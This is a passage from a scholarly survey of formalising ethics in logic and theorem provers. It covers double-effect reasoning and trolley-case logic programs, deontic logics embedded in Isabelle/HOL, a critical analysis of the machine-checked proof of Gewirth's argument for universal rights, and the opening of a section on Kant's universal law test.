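The group later applied the 2017 conditions, again without C5, to an AI system that can lock guns. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) describes simulations in which the system locks the gun of a man who is about to shoot innocent people, but leaves a gun unlocked when the person using it will kill the attacker and save four police officers. On a laptop, ShadowProver took less than a second to prove that the first gun must be locked, and 3 seconds to prove that the second must not be locked.

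The main ethical premise forbids preventing another person from achieving their goals unless double effect overrides the prohibition. It comes from an account on which killing is wrong because it prevents the victim from reaching any future goal. The premise becomes circular when combined with C1, under which an act complies with double effect only if it is not forbidden. The act can consistently be treated as either compliant and not forbidden or noncompliant and forbidden, so a programmer has to decide which condition to check first or exempt this prohibition from C1. The premise is also so broad that a system that locks a gun needs an override, because it knowingly stops the gunman from achieving his goal.

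C4 would forbid killing the attacker as a means to saving the officers. The killing looks like such a means, but the 2017 definition does not count it as one, because removing every formula that mentions the attacker also removes the attack, and the officers are still alive. The definition therefore permits this kind of defence, as Bringsjord and colleagues want, but for a reason that applies to anyone whose presence is dangerous. For example, F4 would not rule out a robot killing an infectious patient to protect the rest of the ward.

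### Learning from admired people

The group took a different approach to virtue ethics, in which acting well depends on good character. Two papers, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018) and *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines* (2019), present a formal model of an agent that learns virtues from exemplars, the people it admires. The agent is supposed to generalise from what its exemplars do, so programmers do not have to write out what a kind or honest person does in each situation. Govindarajulu and colleagues think virtue ethics also needs the features that DDE* needs, such as operators for several mental states at particular times.

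This moves the ethical judgment from the rules for acting to the conditions for admiring someone. A robot nurse that admires speed might choose a colleague who skips safety checks as its exemplar. The robot also learns traits by generalising from examples, which is not deduction, so a later proof that an act expresses a learned trait does not guarantee that the trait is a virtue. In 2017, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord considered it an open question whether existing learning methods could acquire a principle as complex as double effect.

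### The same cases as logic programs

Other researchers formalised double effect without modal operators. A logic program consists of rules of the form "A holds if B and C hold", and treats a statement as false when it cannot derive it. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*, wrote such programs for six trolley cases. In each case five people are in danger, and saving them kills one man. The verdicts are those that John Mikhail reports for people from diverse populations:

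| Case | What saves the five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Bystander | a switch to a side track where a man is standing | permissible |
| Footbridge | shoving a heavy man onto the track | impermissible |
| Loop track | a switch to a loop where a heavy man slows the trolley | impermissible |
| Man in front | a switch to a track where a heavy object slows the trolley, with a man in front of the object | permissible |
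| Drop man | a switch that drops a heavy man onto the track | impermissible |
| Collapse bridge | a switch that collapses a footbridge with a man on it | permissible |

The program assumes each decision in turn, such as watching or throwing the switch, and derives how the story ends. It discards any ending that involves an intentional killing. If watching and acting both remain, it compares the number of deaths. Its verdicts matched those in the table.

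In most of the cases, a killing counts as intentional if the object that stops the trolley is human. This simple test for a means gives the right results because a heavy object stops the trolley in "man in front" and the bridge itself stops it in "collapse bridge". In the bystander case, Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote the label "not intentional" directly into the rule. They did much the same for triple effect, with one label for hitting a man who was already on the loop and another for hitting a man whom the agent has shoved there. Only the second counts as intentional killing. The program then permits throwing the switch in the ordinary loop case, but the programmers had already built Kamm's distinction into the labels.

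They also tried variants, such as a footbridge with either a man or a rock on it. The program pushes the rock if there is one and otherwise watches, but they had to write a special preference rule for this variant. Their general rule compares acting only with watching, not with other ways to rescue people. Given a harmless brake and a switch that kills one person, the rule would keep both options, as would the clauses without F5.

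In 2015, Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia also formalised double effect as a logic program. According to Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, Berreby and her colleagues deliberately avoided counterfactuals, whereas Pereira and Saptawijaya used them in 2016 to decide whether a harm is a means.

### Are logic programs expressive enough?

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord credit both groups with some of the first formal models of double effect that a computer could run, but object that their languages are too weak. Both systems are extensional, so adding knowledge or intention risks the kind of contradiction seen in the case of the killer and the knife. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also argue that formalizing the doctrine requires mental operators that apply to quantified sentences, as well as quantifiers over utilities. They call Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2016 work "truly excellent"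 but not expressive enough, because it is propositional.

The trolley programs of *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* avoid the contradiction about the knife because they contain no sentences about what an agent knows or intends. They can use variables as well as sentence letters, as in "X is human and X stops the trolley", although each rule is shorthand for its instances. But they cannot distinguish two agents who do the same thing with different intentions. In Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's example, two self-driving cars must each hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so. The doctrine permits only the other car's action, even though the physical facts are the same. A program that infers intention from what stops a trolley would have to give both cars the same verdict.

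This is a good argument for representing intentions separately, but the 2017 simulations do not support it. They include no pair of agents like the two cars, and the clause that distinguishes switching from pushing is about causes, not intentions. On the trolley problems alone, the logic programs do at least as well, covering six cases to the simulations' two. The logic programs are also easier to run because a short list of people and objects leaves only finitely many possibilities to check.

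Intentions can also be represented without DCEC. In 2016, Martin Mose Bentzen proposed a formal semantics for double effect, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord criticised for having no implementation. Bentzen co-authored a software library that appeared in 2017. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017) describe each situation once, as a "causal agency model", and can then apply double effect, utilitarianism or a principle based on Pareto improvement to the same description. This makes it easier to see where the principles give different verdicts on a case than when the principle and the description of the case are parts of one program.

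## Embedding deontic logics in higher-order logic

Many of the programs described so far handle only one kind of logic. ShadowProver works with the cognitive calculi, and Lyon and van Berkel's algorithm works with deontic STIT logics, so comparing these logics requires both programs. The computer scientist Christoph Benzmüller and several collaborators instead define the operators of each logic inside higher-order logic (HOL), whose quantifiers range over properties and functions as well as individuals, and then use existing HOL provers. They mostly work in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Its Sledgehammer command sends a problem to several automatic provers, and its Nitpick command searches for a finite model or countermodel.

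### Sentences as properties of worlds

Benzmüller and Paulson (2009), in *Quantified Multimodal Logics in Simple Type Theory*, worked out the method for modal logics with quantifiers. They treat a modal sentence as a property of worlds. "Ana gets an answer", for example, becomes the property that a world has if Ana gets an answer there. In HOL, a property is a function that returns true or false, and "λw. ..." stands for the function that takes a world w and returns the value of whatever follows the dot. If R w v means that v is accessible from w, the main definitions are:

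¬A := λw. ¬(A w)

A → B := λw. (A w → B w)

□A := λw. ∀v (R w v → A v)

◇A := λw. ∃v (R w v ∧ A v)

∀x A(x) := λw. ∀x (A x w)

The symbols on the left belong to the modal logic and those on the right to HOL. A sentence is valid if it is true at every world, which is written ∀w (A w) in HOL. Axiom K and the rule of necessitation follow from these definitions. Adding the assumption that every world has an accessible world, which corresponds to axiom D, gives SDL.

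Here is the translation of "possibly, for all x, P(x)":

1. ◇∀x P(x)
2. ◇(λu. ∀x (P x u)) (definition of the modal "for all")
3. λw. ∃v (R w v ∧ (λu. ∀x (P x u)) v) (definition of ◇)
4. λw. ∃v (R w v ∧ ∀x (P x v)) (putting v in place of u)

Line 4 contains no modal operators, so an ordinary HOL prover can work with it. The user types and reads line 1, and Isabelle unfolds it in the background.

The modal quantifier can be defined in one line because it reuses HOL's own method of binding variables. In HOL, only λ binds variables, and ∀x is shorthand for applying a constant, Π, to a function written with λ. Π tests whether that function returns true for every argument. The same definition covers quantifiers over acts, times or properties.

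This quantifier ranges over the same individuals at every world, so the Barcan formula is valid. ∀x O G(x) unfolds to λw. ∀x ∀v (R w v → G x v), and O ∀x G(x) unfolds to λw. ∀v (R w v → ∀x G x v), which are equivalent in classical logic. Anyone who rejects the formula can define a second quantifier that ranges, at each world, only over the individuals that exist there. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (Benzmüller, Kirchner and Pasetto, 2026) gives the code for both quantifiers.

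Names need similar care because HOL lets equal terms replace each other everywhere. If a programmer writes "Moe = owner(knife)" as a plain HOL equation, the contradiction about the detective and the knife returns. To avoid it, the programmer has to make "the owner of the knife" a function of worlds, so that Moe owns the knife in the actual world but someone else owns it in some world compatible with what the detective knows.

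Definitions cannot introduce a contradiction, so an embedding like this is consistent if HOL is consistent and the few added assumptions, such as the one behind axiom D, have a model. DCEC has no comparable guarantee.

### LogiKEy and system E

In a 2020 journal article, Benzmüller and colleagues turned the technique into a general method called LogiKEy. It has three layers on top of HOL. The first contains the deontic logics and their combinations, the second contains ethical or legal theories written in those logics, and the third applies the theories to particular systems. One example is a smart home that has to comply with data protection law when it processes its residents' data. Problems found at a higher layer can be a reason to change a lower one, including the logic itself.

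Their worked example for the first layer is Åqvist's system E, in which A is obligatory given B if all the best B-worlds are A-worlds. In HOL this becomes

O(A/B) := λw. ∀v ((B v ∧ ∀u (B u → v ≽ u)) → A v)

The part before the arrow means that v is one of the best B-worlds. The variable w does not appear after the dot, so a conditional obligation that is true at one world is true at all of them. The whole embedding takes about 30 lines of code.

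A mistake in those lines would produce a different logic, so each embedding needs a proof that it is faithful. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2019), in *Åqvist's Dyadic Deontic Logic E in HOL*, proved that a formula is valid in system E if and only if its translation is valid in HOL. They showed how to convert any preference model into a HOL model with the same worlds, ranking and true sentences, and back, so a countermodel in either logic yields one in the other. They wrote the proof on paper, and it covers the definitions rather than the code, so Benzmüller and his collaborators also recommend testing the code against benchmark problems.

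The tools can also answer questions about the logic itself. Suppose the ranking of worlds is transitive, so that if s is at least as good as t, and t as u, then s is at least as good as u. Isabelle proved that this makes the following principle valid, which David Lewis called CV:

(O(A/B) ∧ ¬O(¬C/B)) → O(A/B ∧ C)

In words, if A is obligatory given B, and C is permitted given B, then A is still obligatory given both B and C. Nitpick then found a model in which CV holds but the ranking is not transitive, so the converse fails.

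As written, that query concerned only one choice of A, B and C, but even requiring CV for all sentences would not force transitivity. A counterexample has three worlds in a circle, each strictly better than the next. No world is best among all three, so nothing is permitted given a tautology, and CV holds trivially in that case. Among any two of the worlds, one is best, and it stays best if the other is ruled out. CV therefore holds for every choice of sentences, although the ranking is not transitive.

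### Peter's data

Benzmüller and colleagues tested SDL and system E on a case from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the regulation, personal data must be processed lawfully, and data that has been processed unlawfully must be erased. They add a duty from outside the regulation, such as a contract with a customer, to keep data that has been processed lawfully. A company has processed some data, d1, unlawfully. The data belongs to Peter, who is European, so the regulation protects it. In SDL, the norms and the fact are:

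A1: ∀d (Protected(d) → O Lawful(d))

A2: ∀d ((Protected(d) ∧ ¬Lawful(d)) → O Erase(d))

A3: ∀d O((Protected(d) ∧ Lawful(d)) → ¬Erase(d))

Fact: ¬Lawful(d1)

This is Chisholm's puzzle again, with erasure as the contrary-to-duty obligation:

1. Protected(d1), at every world (Peter is European and owns d1)
2. O Lawful(d1) (from 1 and A1)
3. O Erase(d1) (from 1, the fact and A2)
4. O ¬Erase(d1) (from 1, 2 and A3, by axiom K)
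5. ⊥ (from 3 and 4, by axiom D)

Isabelle found a proof of the contradiction within a few milliseconds, and Nitpick found no model. The provers also derived that the data ought to be erased, that it ought not to be erased, and that Mary ought to be killed. Mary is the only other person in the file, and no norm mentions her. The proof about Mary did not use axiom D, because lines 3 and 4 alone make everything obligatory, as in Chisholm's puzzle.

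For system E, the norms become conditional obligations:

A1: ∀d O(Lawful(d) / Protected(d))

A2: ∀d O(Erase(d) / Protected(d) ∧ ¬Lawful(d))

A3: ∀d O(¬Erase(d) / Protected(d) ∧ Lawful(d))

This time Nitpick found a model, the provers ran out of time looking for a contradiction, and Nitpick found a countermodel to the claim that Mary ought to be killed. A model with three worlds is enough to see why:

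| Rank | What happens to Peter's data | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| 1, best | processed lawfully and kept | lives |
| 2 | processed unlawfully and erased | lives |
| 3, worst (actual) | processed unlawfully and kept | lives |

All three norms are true in this model, and Mary lives in the best world, so there is no obligation to kill her.

The published test of system E does not check whether the company ought to erase the data, which is what the company would ask first. Given that the data was processed unlawfully, it ought to be erased, by A2. Without that condition, O Erase(d1) is false in the model above, and O ¬Erase(d1) follows from the norms, because in the best worlds the data is processed lawfully and the company keeps it. A program that uses system E therefore has to include the violation as a condition when it checks for an obligation.

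The file states the violation only for the actual world, which Isabelle marks with a small subscript. Omitting the subscript would be risky. ¬Lawful(d1) would become a settled fact, true at every world, while A1 would still require the best worlds to be lawful. There would then be no best worlds, and the obligation to kill Mary would return. Nitpick could still report that the premises are consistent, because system E allows rankings without a best world.

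The test is also small. The file declares exactly two pieces of data and two people, so each "for all" covers only two cases. Benzmüller and colleagues describe it as a first assessment and accept that a theorem prover isn't needed to learn that system E handles such cases and SDL does not. The test is useful because it shows that the code behaves as the theory predicts.

### Why leave the choice of logic open?

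Benzmüller and colleagues expect the search for the most suitable deontic logic to stay open for a long time, so they want users to be able to change logics as they work. They also doubt that legal texts can often be simplified enough for propositional logic. Real applications tend to combine obligation with time, knowledge or agency, which requires combinations of logics that no existing prover was built for. Running all the candidate logics on the same software also makes comparisons between them fairer.

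*Many Logics, One Methodology* criticises "logical imperialism", the practice of building large libraries on one foundation whose assumptions users soon stop noticing. An obvious objection is that LogiKEy does the same with HOL. Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto (2026), in *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic*, answer that they chose HOL for its expressiveness and mature tools, and that the method would work with another host logic.

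HOL suits some logics better than others. Embedding a logic means writing down its truth conditions, which is easy for SDL and system E. Input/output logic has procedures instead of truth conditions, and by 2020 researchers had only done first experiments with two of its operations. DCEC gets its meaning from rules of proof, so one would have to encode the rules themselves and lose much of the technique's convenience.

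Being free to choose the logic also makes it easier to get the answer one wants. Users of LogiKEy are supposed to revise an earlier step, possibly the logic, whenever the conclusions do not match expectations. That is sensible when the conclusion is that Mary must die. But the expectations themselves may be in dispute, and then a logic adjusted to match them gives them no independent support.

### Undecidability and infinite models

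Many people who build knowledge-based systems are sceptical of HOL because it is undecidable. Benzmüller and colleagues reply that the problems people actually pose are often much easier than HOL in general. For example, the claim that □(A ∧ B) is valid becomes

∀w ∀v (¬R w v ∨ (A v ∧ B v))

which belongs to the guarded fragment, a part of first-order logic in which a program can always settle whether a formula is valid. Isabelle/HOL passes such problems on to specialised solvers.

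They also argue that the tools perform well in practice. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, report that Isabelle checked their file on system E and its extensions, solving 82 problems, in 1 minute 50 seconds on an ordinary Apple computer with 8 GB of memory. Nitpick found 40 models and countermodels in 15 seconds. Its output was also more informative than Sledgehammer's, because it printed each model in full, whereas Sledgehammer listed the premises used in a proof but not the steps.

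This is a good reply for quantified deontic logics, which are undecidable anyway. Propositional system E is decidable, so embedding it gives up a guaranteed answer in exchange for flexibility. The 82 problems were also mostly textbook facts with known answers, unlike the questions a robot would need to answer.

Logics that require infinite models are a harder problem, because Nitpick searches only finite ones. In a master's thesis, Paul Meder embedded T-STIT, a temporal logic of agency devised by Emiliano Lorini. The axioms of T-STIT can be true only in infinite models, so Nitpick can neither confirm that a set of norms is consistent nor find a counterexample to an invalid inference. Meder therefore found it of no use for experiments like the one with Peter's data.

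One can run into this without choosing an exotic logic. Parent and Benzmüller formalised a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit about three possible populations. In A, everyone has a very good life. A+ adds some people whose lives are worth living but less good. B has as many people as A+, all equally well off, with an average slightly above that of A+ but below that of A. Three judgments seem plausible:

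- A is better than B.
- A+ is at least as good as A, since adding lives worth living does not make things worse.
- B is better than A+, since it is more equal and has a higher average.

In the formal version, "A is at least as good as B" means that A is permitted given A or B, and "A is better than B" means that B is also forbidden given A or B. If the ranking of worlds is transitive and "best" means at least as good as every alternative, Sledgehammer derives a contradiction. Without transitivity, Nitpick finds a model with three worlds. Some philosophers therefore attribute the puzzle to transitivity.

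Parent and Benzmüller then changed the meaning of "best" to "no alternative is strictly better", and kept transitivity. Sledgehammer again derived a contradiction for models with up to seven worlds, and for larger ones both tools ran out of time. It would have been natural to conclude that the judgments are inconsistent. They are not, as a proof by hand showed:

1. By the second judgment, some A+ world is best among the worlds where A or A+ is true.
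2. By the third, some world is better than that one, and it must be a B-world, or the first world would not have been best.
3. By the first, some world is better still. By transitivity it also beats the world in step 1, so it too must be a B-world.
4. Step 3 applies again to this new world, and so on forever.

The three judgments can be true together, but only if there is an endless series of better and better B-worlds. Nitpick could not have found such a model. Parent and Benzmüller don't recommend this solution because, with this meaning of "best", an endless series can leave no best world, which brings back the obligation to kill Mary.

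### The library in 2026

The library's other main dyadic logic, by Carmo and Jones, distinguishes ideal from actual obligations. Benzmüller, Farjami and Parent (2018), in *Faithful Semantical Embedding of a Dyadic Deontic Logic in HOL*, proved that its embedding is faithful too. A faithful embedding also reproduces the original logic's faults, so if the embedded conditions include the three that Kjos-Hanssen used, a prover should be able to derive Jones's duty to paint his roof red.

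Researchers have recently begun to replace the pen-and-paper proofs of faithfulness with machine-checked ones. The embeddings above are "shallow", which means that each formula is a HOL function and its original syntax is not recorded. In a "deep" embedding, formulas are structured data, and a separate function assigns them truth values. When both embeddings are in the same file, Isabelle can check that they make the same formulas valid. By May 2026 this check had succeeded for propositional and first-order modal logic, and *Many Logics, One Methodology* lists further logics as future work.

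*Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* describes newer additions, including embeddings for a right to know and for mental privacy, and a program that draws Nitpick's models as labelled graphs. Benzmüller has also moved one large example, Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God, to the proof assistant Lean. The method's best-known success came from earlier work on that argument, when the prover Leo-II found a contradiction in Gödel's original axioms that people had overlooked. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (2026) combines LogiKEy with language models. The most ambitious ethical theory in the library is Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. David Fuenmayor and Benzmüller extended the Carmo and Jones embedding to encode it.

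## Gewirth's argument for universal rights, checked by machine

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) published his argument in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wanted to derive a moral principle from non-moral premises that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept. Under his principle of generic consistency, everyone should respect their own rights to freedom and well-being and those of the people their actions affect.

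### From a purpose to a right

In the account given by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, an agent reasons roughly like this:

1. I am doing something for a purpose, E.
2. I consider E good.
3. Since I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose at all, they are necessary goods for me.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. Other people ought not to interfere with them, so I have a right to them.
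6. My only ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so every such agent has it.

"Good" in line 2 means only that the agent finds the purpose worth achieving, so a burglar's purpose is good for the burglar. Freedom is control over one's behaviour through one's own unforced choices. Well-being includes life, health, food and education, as well as not being robbed or slandered. Strictly speaking, Gewirth concludes only that every agent must accept that all agents have these rights, or else contradict the fact that it is an agent. He does not conclude that all agents have them.

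Philosophers have disputed the move from line 4 to line 5 more than any other. Gewirth defends it by contradiction, in steps listed in the Pomona College course handout *Gewirth's Argument* (2021). Suppose I deny that other people ought to refrain from interfering. Then they may interfere, so it is permissible for me to lack freedom and well-being, which contradicts what I have already accepted, that I must have them.

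The weak point in the argument is the word "must". A chess player can think that she must keep her queen and also that her opponent may take it, because she needs it for purposes her opponent doesn't share. R. M. Hare similarly objected that other people don't acquire an obligation just because I want something from them. Alasdair MacIntyre did not dispute the argument as far as the necessary goods, but questioned the step from those goods to rights. A recent defence of Gewirth, *If You Can Understand This Essay, Then You Have Moral Rights*, replies that MacIntyre attacked a position Gewirth did not hold.

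In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth replies that the right in line 5 is only "prudential". The agent claims it in its own interest, and it becomes a moral right in line 6. This makes line 5 easier to accept but line 6 harder. If my right is just a demand I have reason to make, every other agent has reason to make such a demand too, but it doesn't follow that I have reason to meet theirs.

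### A logic for "I", "ought" and "every purpose"

In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL. They had to combine several logics because the argument involves obligation and possibility, is stated in the first person, and includes claims about every purpose.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used Carmo and Jones's logic for obligation, in which O(φ/σ) means that φ is obligatory given σ, and Oᵢφ means that φ is ideally obligatory. The logic also has two kinds of possibility: ◇ₐφ means that φ could still be true given what the agents have decided, and ◇ₚφ means that φ could be true under that decision or another one they could have made. In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019), Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe their combined logic as immune to the contrary-to-duty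 paradoxes. But their Isabelle file contains the three conditions from which Kjos-Hanssen derived Jones's duty to paint his roof red, so their logic has the same problem.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller used David Kaplan's logic of demonstratives to formalize the word "I". A sentence such as "I am hungry" is true or false only in a context, which here consists of a speaker and a world. Some sentences are true in every context without being necessarily true. For example, whoever says "I am speaking" is speaking but could have kept quiet. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller thought truth in every context was a suitable way to formalize what every agent must accept from its own point of view. They added an operator □ᴰ, where □ᴰφ means that φ is true in every context, and read □ᴰφ as "φ is true a priori".

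The quantifiers range over individuals, properties and purposes. Writing FWB for the property of having freedom and well-being, "everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose" becomes

∀P ∀a NeedsForPurpose(a, FWB, P)

The two main definitions are:

PPA(a) := ∃E ActsOnPurpose(a, E)

RightTo(a, φ) := Oᵢ ∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, φ(a))

PPA stands for Gewirth's "prospective purposive agent", which the definition treats as anyone who acts on some purpose. Someone has a right to a property if, ideally, nobody interferes with their having it. Gewirth meant more by a right than this, because his principle also requires people to help those who cannot secure freedom and well-being by themselves, when they can help without comparable loss to themselves. The definition also makes no exception for consent, so under it a surgeon still has a duty not to interfere with a patient who has agreed to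 an anaesthetic.

### The proof, line by line

Most of the work in the proof is done by four axioms, whose names are shortened here:

Goodness2: Good(a, P) ∧ NeedsForPurpose(a, M, P) → Good(a, M(a))

Goodness3: ◇ₚφ → O(φ / □ᴰGood(a, φ))

OughtToCan: Oᵢφ → Oᵢ◇ₐφ

Interference: ∃b InterferesWith(b, φ) ↔ ¬◇ₐφ

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I act on purpose E | assumption |
| 2 | E is good for me | Goodness1: whatever people act on is good for them |
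| 3 | I need FWB for every purpose | FWB1, the formula about needs above |
| 4 | □ᴰGood(I, FWB(I)) | Goodness2: whatever I need for a good purpose is good for me |
| 5 | O(FWB(I) / □ᴰGood(I, FWB(I))) | Goodness3 |
| 6 | OᵢFWB(I) | from 4 and 5, with FWB2 and FWB3: anyone could have FWB and could lack it |
| 7 | Oᵢ◇ₐFWB(I) | OughtToCan |
| 8 | Oᵢ ∀b ¬InterferesWith(b, FWB(I)) | Interference |
| 9 | RightTo(I, FWB) | definition of a right |

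The purpose E was arbitrary, so anyone who acts on a purpose has the right. Isabelle verifies the whole proof in under a second on a standard laptop.

The 2018 theorem was that each agent has a right to freedom and well-being from their own perspective. An egoist could accept this, since it doesn't require Ana to recognise Ben's right. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger theorem, that every agent has the right from every perspective. The proof is nearly the same, with an arbitrary individual in place of "I". This works because the axioms already apply to everyone from every perspective. Goodness3, for example, connects what is good for Ben with what ought to be, no matter who is speaking. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller stress that the generalisation to all agents is purely logical and presupposes no universal moral principle. That is true of the last step, but Goodness3 looks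 very much like a universal moral principle.

### The premises Gewirth left out

Gewirth stated Goodness1 and Goodness2 himself. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller found they had to add Goodness3, OughtToCan and Interference, as well as an axiom that anyone who is an agent in one context is an agent in all of them. In *Normative Reasoning with Expressive Logic Combinations*, they credit the provers with revealing "hidden issues" in the argument. Elsewhere they call these issues minor, which seems wrong for Goodness3.

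Lines 1 to 4 are about what the agent does, needs and values. Obligation first appears in line 5, and Goodness3 is the only axiom that leads from those earlier claims to obligation. Without it, the remaining axioms have a model in which people act on purposes and value their freedom, but nothing is obligatory and nobody has any rights. The formal proof therefore assumes the disputed step. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they added the axiom to make the proof correct, and explain it as the intuitive idea of "seeking the good".

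The obligation operator also makes the step look smaller than it is, because it doesn't specify who has the obligation. Line 6 means that it ought to be the case that I have freedom and well-being. Gewirth's critics would grant at most that I ought, for my own purposes, to secure them. If the proof used an operator like Horty's, for what a particular agent ought to see to, line 8 would mean that I have a duty to see to it that nobody interferes with me, but not that Ben has a duty to leave me alone. Benzmüller and colleagues leave versions of the proof in logics of agency to future work.

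"Ought implies can" is already a theorem of Carmo and Jones's logic. OughtToCan is a stronger form of it and is close to Gewirth's text, where being obliged to do something implies that one ought to be free to do it.

Interference is harder to accept. It implies that whenever something cannot happen, someone is preventing it, so if an illness leaves Ana unable to walk, somebody must be interfering with her walking. It also implies the converse, that something cannot happen if someone successfully prevents it, which is plausible.

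Fuenmayor and Benzmüller assumed that this axiom holds at every world. When they required it to hold only in every context, like their other axioms, neither the provers nor the model finders could settle whether the proof still worked. It does not, as a model with two worlds shows. I am free in the actual world. In the other world I am not free, although nobody is interfering with me, which the weaker axiom allows because no context is located there. So nobody interferes with me in either world. In this logic, something is ideally obligatory only if it can be violated, so non-interference is not ideally obligatory, and I have no right.

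### An axiom that proves too much

Goodness3 has a more serious fault. In Carmo and Jones's logic, O(φ/σ) can be true only if φ and σ are true together at some world. So if φ is possible, Goodness3 implies that □ᴰGood(a, φ) is true at some world. But this formula means that φ is good for a in every context, and its truth does not vary from world to world. If it is true at one, it is true at all of them. Everything possible is therefore good for everyone, in every context. For example:

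1. Ana could be in prison, and she could be out of it (premise).
2. It is a priori good for Ana that she is in prison (from 1 and Goodness3).
3. It ought to be that Ana is in prison (as in line 6 of the main proof).
4. Ana has a right to be in prison (as in lines 7 to 9).

The same steps show that she has a right to be out of prison. They also give everyone a right to *lack* freedom and well-being, since it is an axiom that anyone could lack them. No contradiction follows, because the logic combines two obligations into one only when both can be met.

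The published proof depends on this fault. The Isabelle file derives line 4 from premises that include Goodness3 and the possibility of having freedom and well-being, but not line 2. So the proof never uses the assumption that I act on a purpose, and the same axioms give the right to individuals who never act. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller call Goodness3 "the weakest implicit premise" they could find, and say that removing □ᴰ would make it much stronger. In this respect, however, removing □ᴰ would weaken the axiom, which would then imply only that each possible thing is good for the agent at some world.

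One can repair the proof by replacing Goodness3 with

(□ᴰGood(a, φ) ∧ ◇ₚφ ∧ ◇ₚ¬φ) → Oᵢφ

Line 4 then needs a different justification, which the axiom about agents provides. An agent acts on some purpose in every context, so in every context it has a good purpose, and the freedom and well-being it needs are good for it too. The rest of the proof works as before, and Ana's right to be in prison no longer follows. But the new axiom is the disputed step itself: if it is a priori good for someone that φ, and φ could be true or false, then φ ought to be true.

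The consistency checks could not reveal the fault, because the axioms are consistent. Nitpick found models with a single world until Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added the axioms that anyone could have or lack freedom and well-being, which required a second world. Its model of the full theory has two worlds, one context and one individual. This one model is enough to prove consistency, but it contains nobody else who could interfere with that individual.

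In the current version of the file, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2026) add two speakers, X and Y, who each regard themselves as agents. Isabelle proves that Y must accept that everyone is obligated not to interfere with X's freedom and well-being. Nitpick again shows that the axioms are consistent by finding a model with one individual, in which X and Y are the same person.

### Was validity ever the issue?

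Critics of Gewirth can object that the machine checked only whether the argument is valid, when they dispute its premises. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is true, so is the conclusion". MacIntyre and Hare doubted that an agent has to accept any such premise, not that rights would follow from one. The formal proof needs an extra premise exactly where they saw a gap.

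Gewirth also held that agents contradict themselves if they reject his principle, which is a stronger claim than that his argument is valid. The Isabelle proof shows only that they contradict themselves if they reject the principle while accepting all the axioms, and an agent can consistently reject Goodness3. A defender would have to argue that this axiom is part of understanding oneself as an agent. Beyleveld defends that general method in *Transcendental Arguments for a Categorical Imperative as Arguments from Agential Self-Understanding*, but a proof assistant cannot settle whether the method succeeds.

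Fuenmayor and Benzmüller can reply that they used Gewirth's theory to show that a computer can handle an ethical argument of this complexity, not to defend the theory. To do that, they had to write down every premise, which is an advantage over prose. A reader of Gewirth's book can miss the change from a prudential "must" to a moral "ought", but in the Isabelle file it is a separate axiom that anyone can delete to see what happens. The file also lists the reasons for each line, so a reader can see that the agent's purpose plays no part in the proof.

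András Kornai proposed Gewirth's principle as a way to limit the risks of artificial general intelligence, and called for a formal check of the argument. In *Safety without alignment*, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023) consider this check done. They suggest that an AI system able to carry out the proof might behave safely "out of logical necessity", and hope that systems will eventually find the principle too compelling to depart from. To get there, they propose training systems on increasingly hard reasoning problems, in a sandbox where the systems can act only through theorem provers.

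However, a system that can carry out a proof need not accept its premises, and a more rational system might be better at noticing which premises it can reject. A system that did accept the 2018 axioms could prove both that people have a right to freedom and that it ought to be the case that they are in prison.

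## Kant's universal law test in formal logic

Immanuel Kant's ethics seems to assume less than Gewirth's argument, which needed an axiom leading from what agents value to what ought to be. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant proposed a test called the Formula of Universal Law: people should act only on a maxim (a principle of action) that they can at the same time will as a universal law. The formula doesn't mention any particular act, so a program might be able to apply it without a programmer first deciding that lying or murder is wrong.

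### Maxims and kinds of contradiction

A maxim is the principle an agent acts on, such as "I will make a false promise in order to get money". It includes an act and a purpose, and the philosopher Onora O'Neill adds the circumstances ("when I am short of cash"). To test a maxim, the agent imagines a world in which everyone acts on it and asks whether they can will that world, and their own action in it, without contradiction, regardless of whether they would like to live there.

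Kant thought that a maxim could fail the test in two ways, as Korsgaard explains in an article on the formula. If a maxim cannot even be thought as a universal law, the failure leads to a strict duty, such as never making false promises. If it can be thought but not willed as a universal law, as in Kant's example of never helping anyone, the failure leads to a looser duty, such as sometimes helping other people.

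Philosophers disagree about what "contradiction" means here. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, sets out the usual readings:

- Logical: nobody could perform the act in the imagined world. If everyone made false promises, the practice of promising would die out, so there would be no promises to make.
- Teleological: the universal law would conflict with purposes that rational agents have by nature. Murder, for example, would conflict with our natural purpose of happiness.
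- Practical: the act would no longer achieve its purpose. A false promise would not get anyone money, because nobody would believe it.

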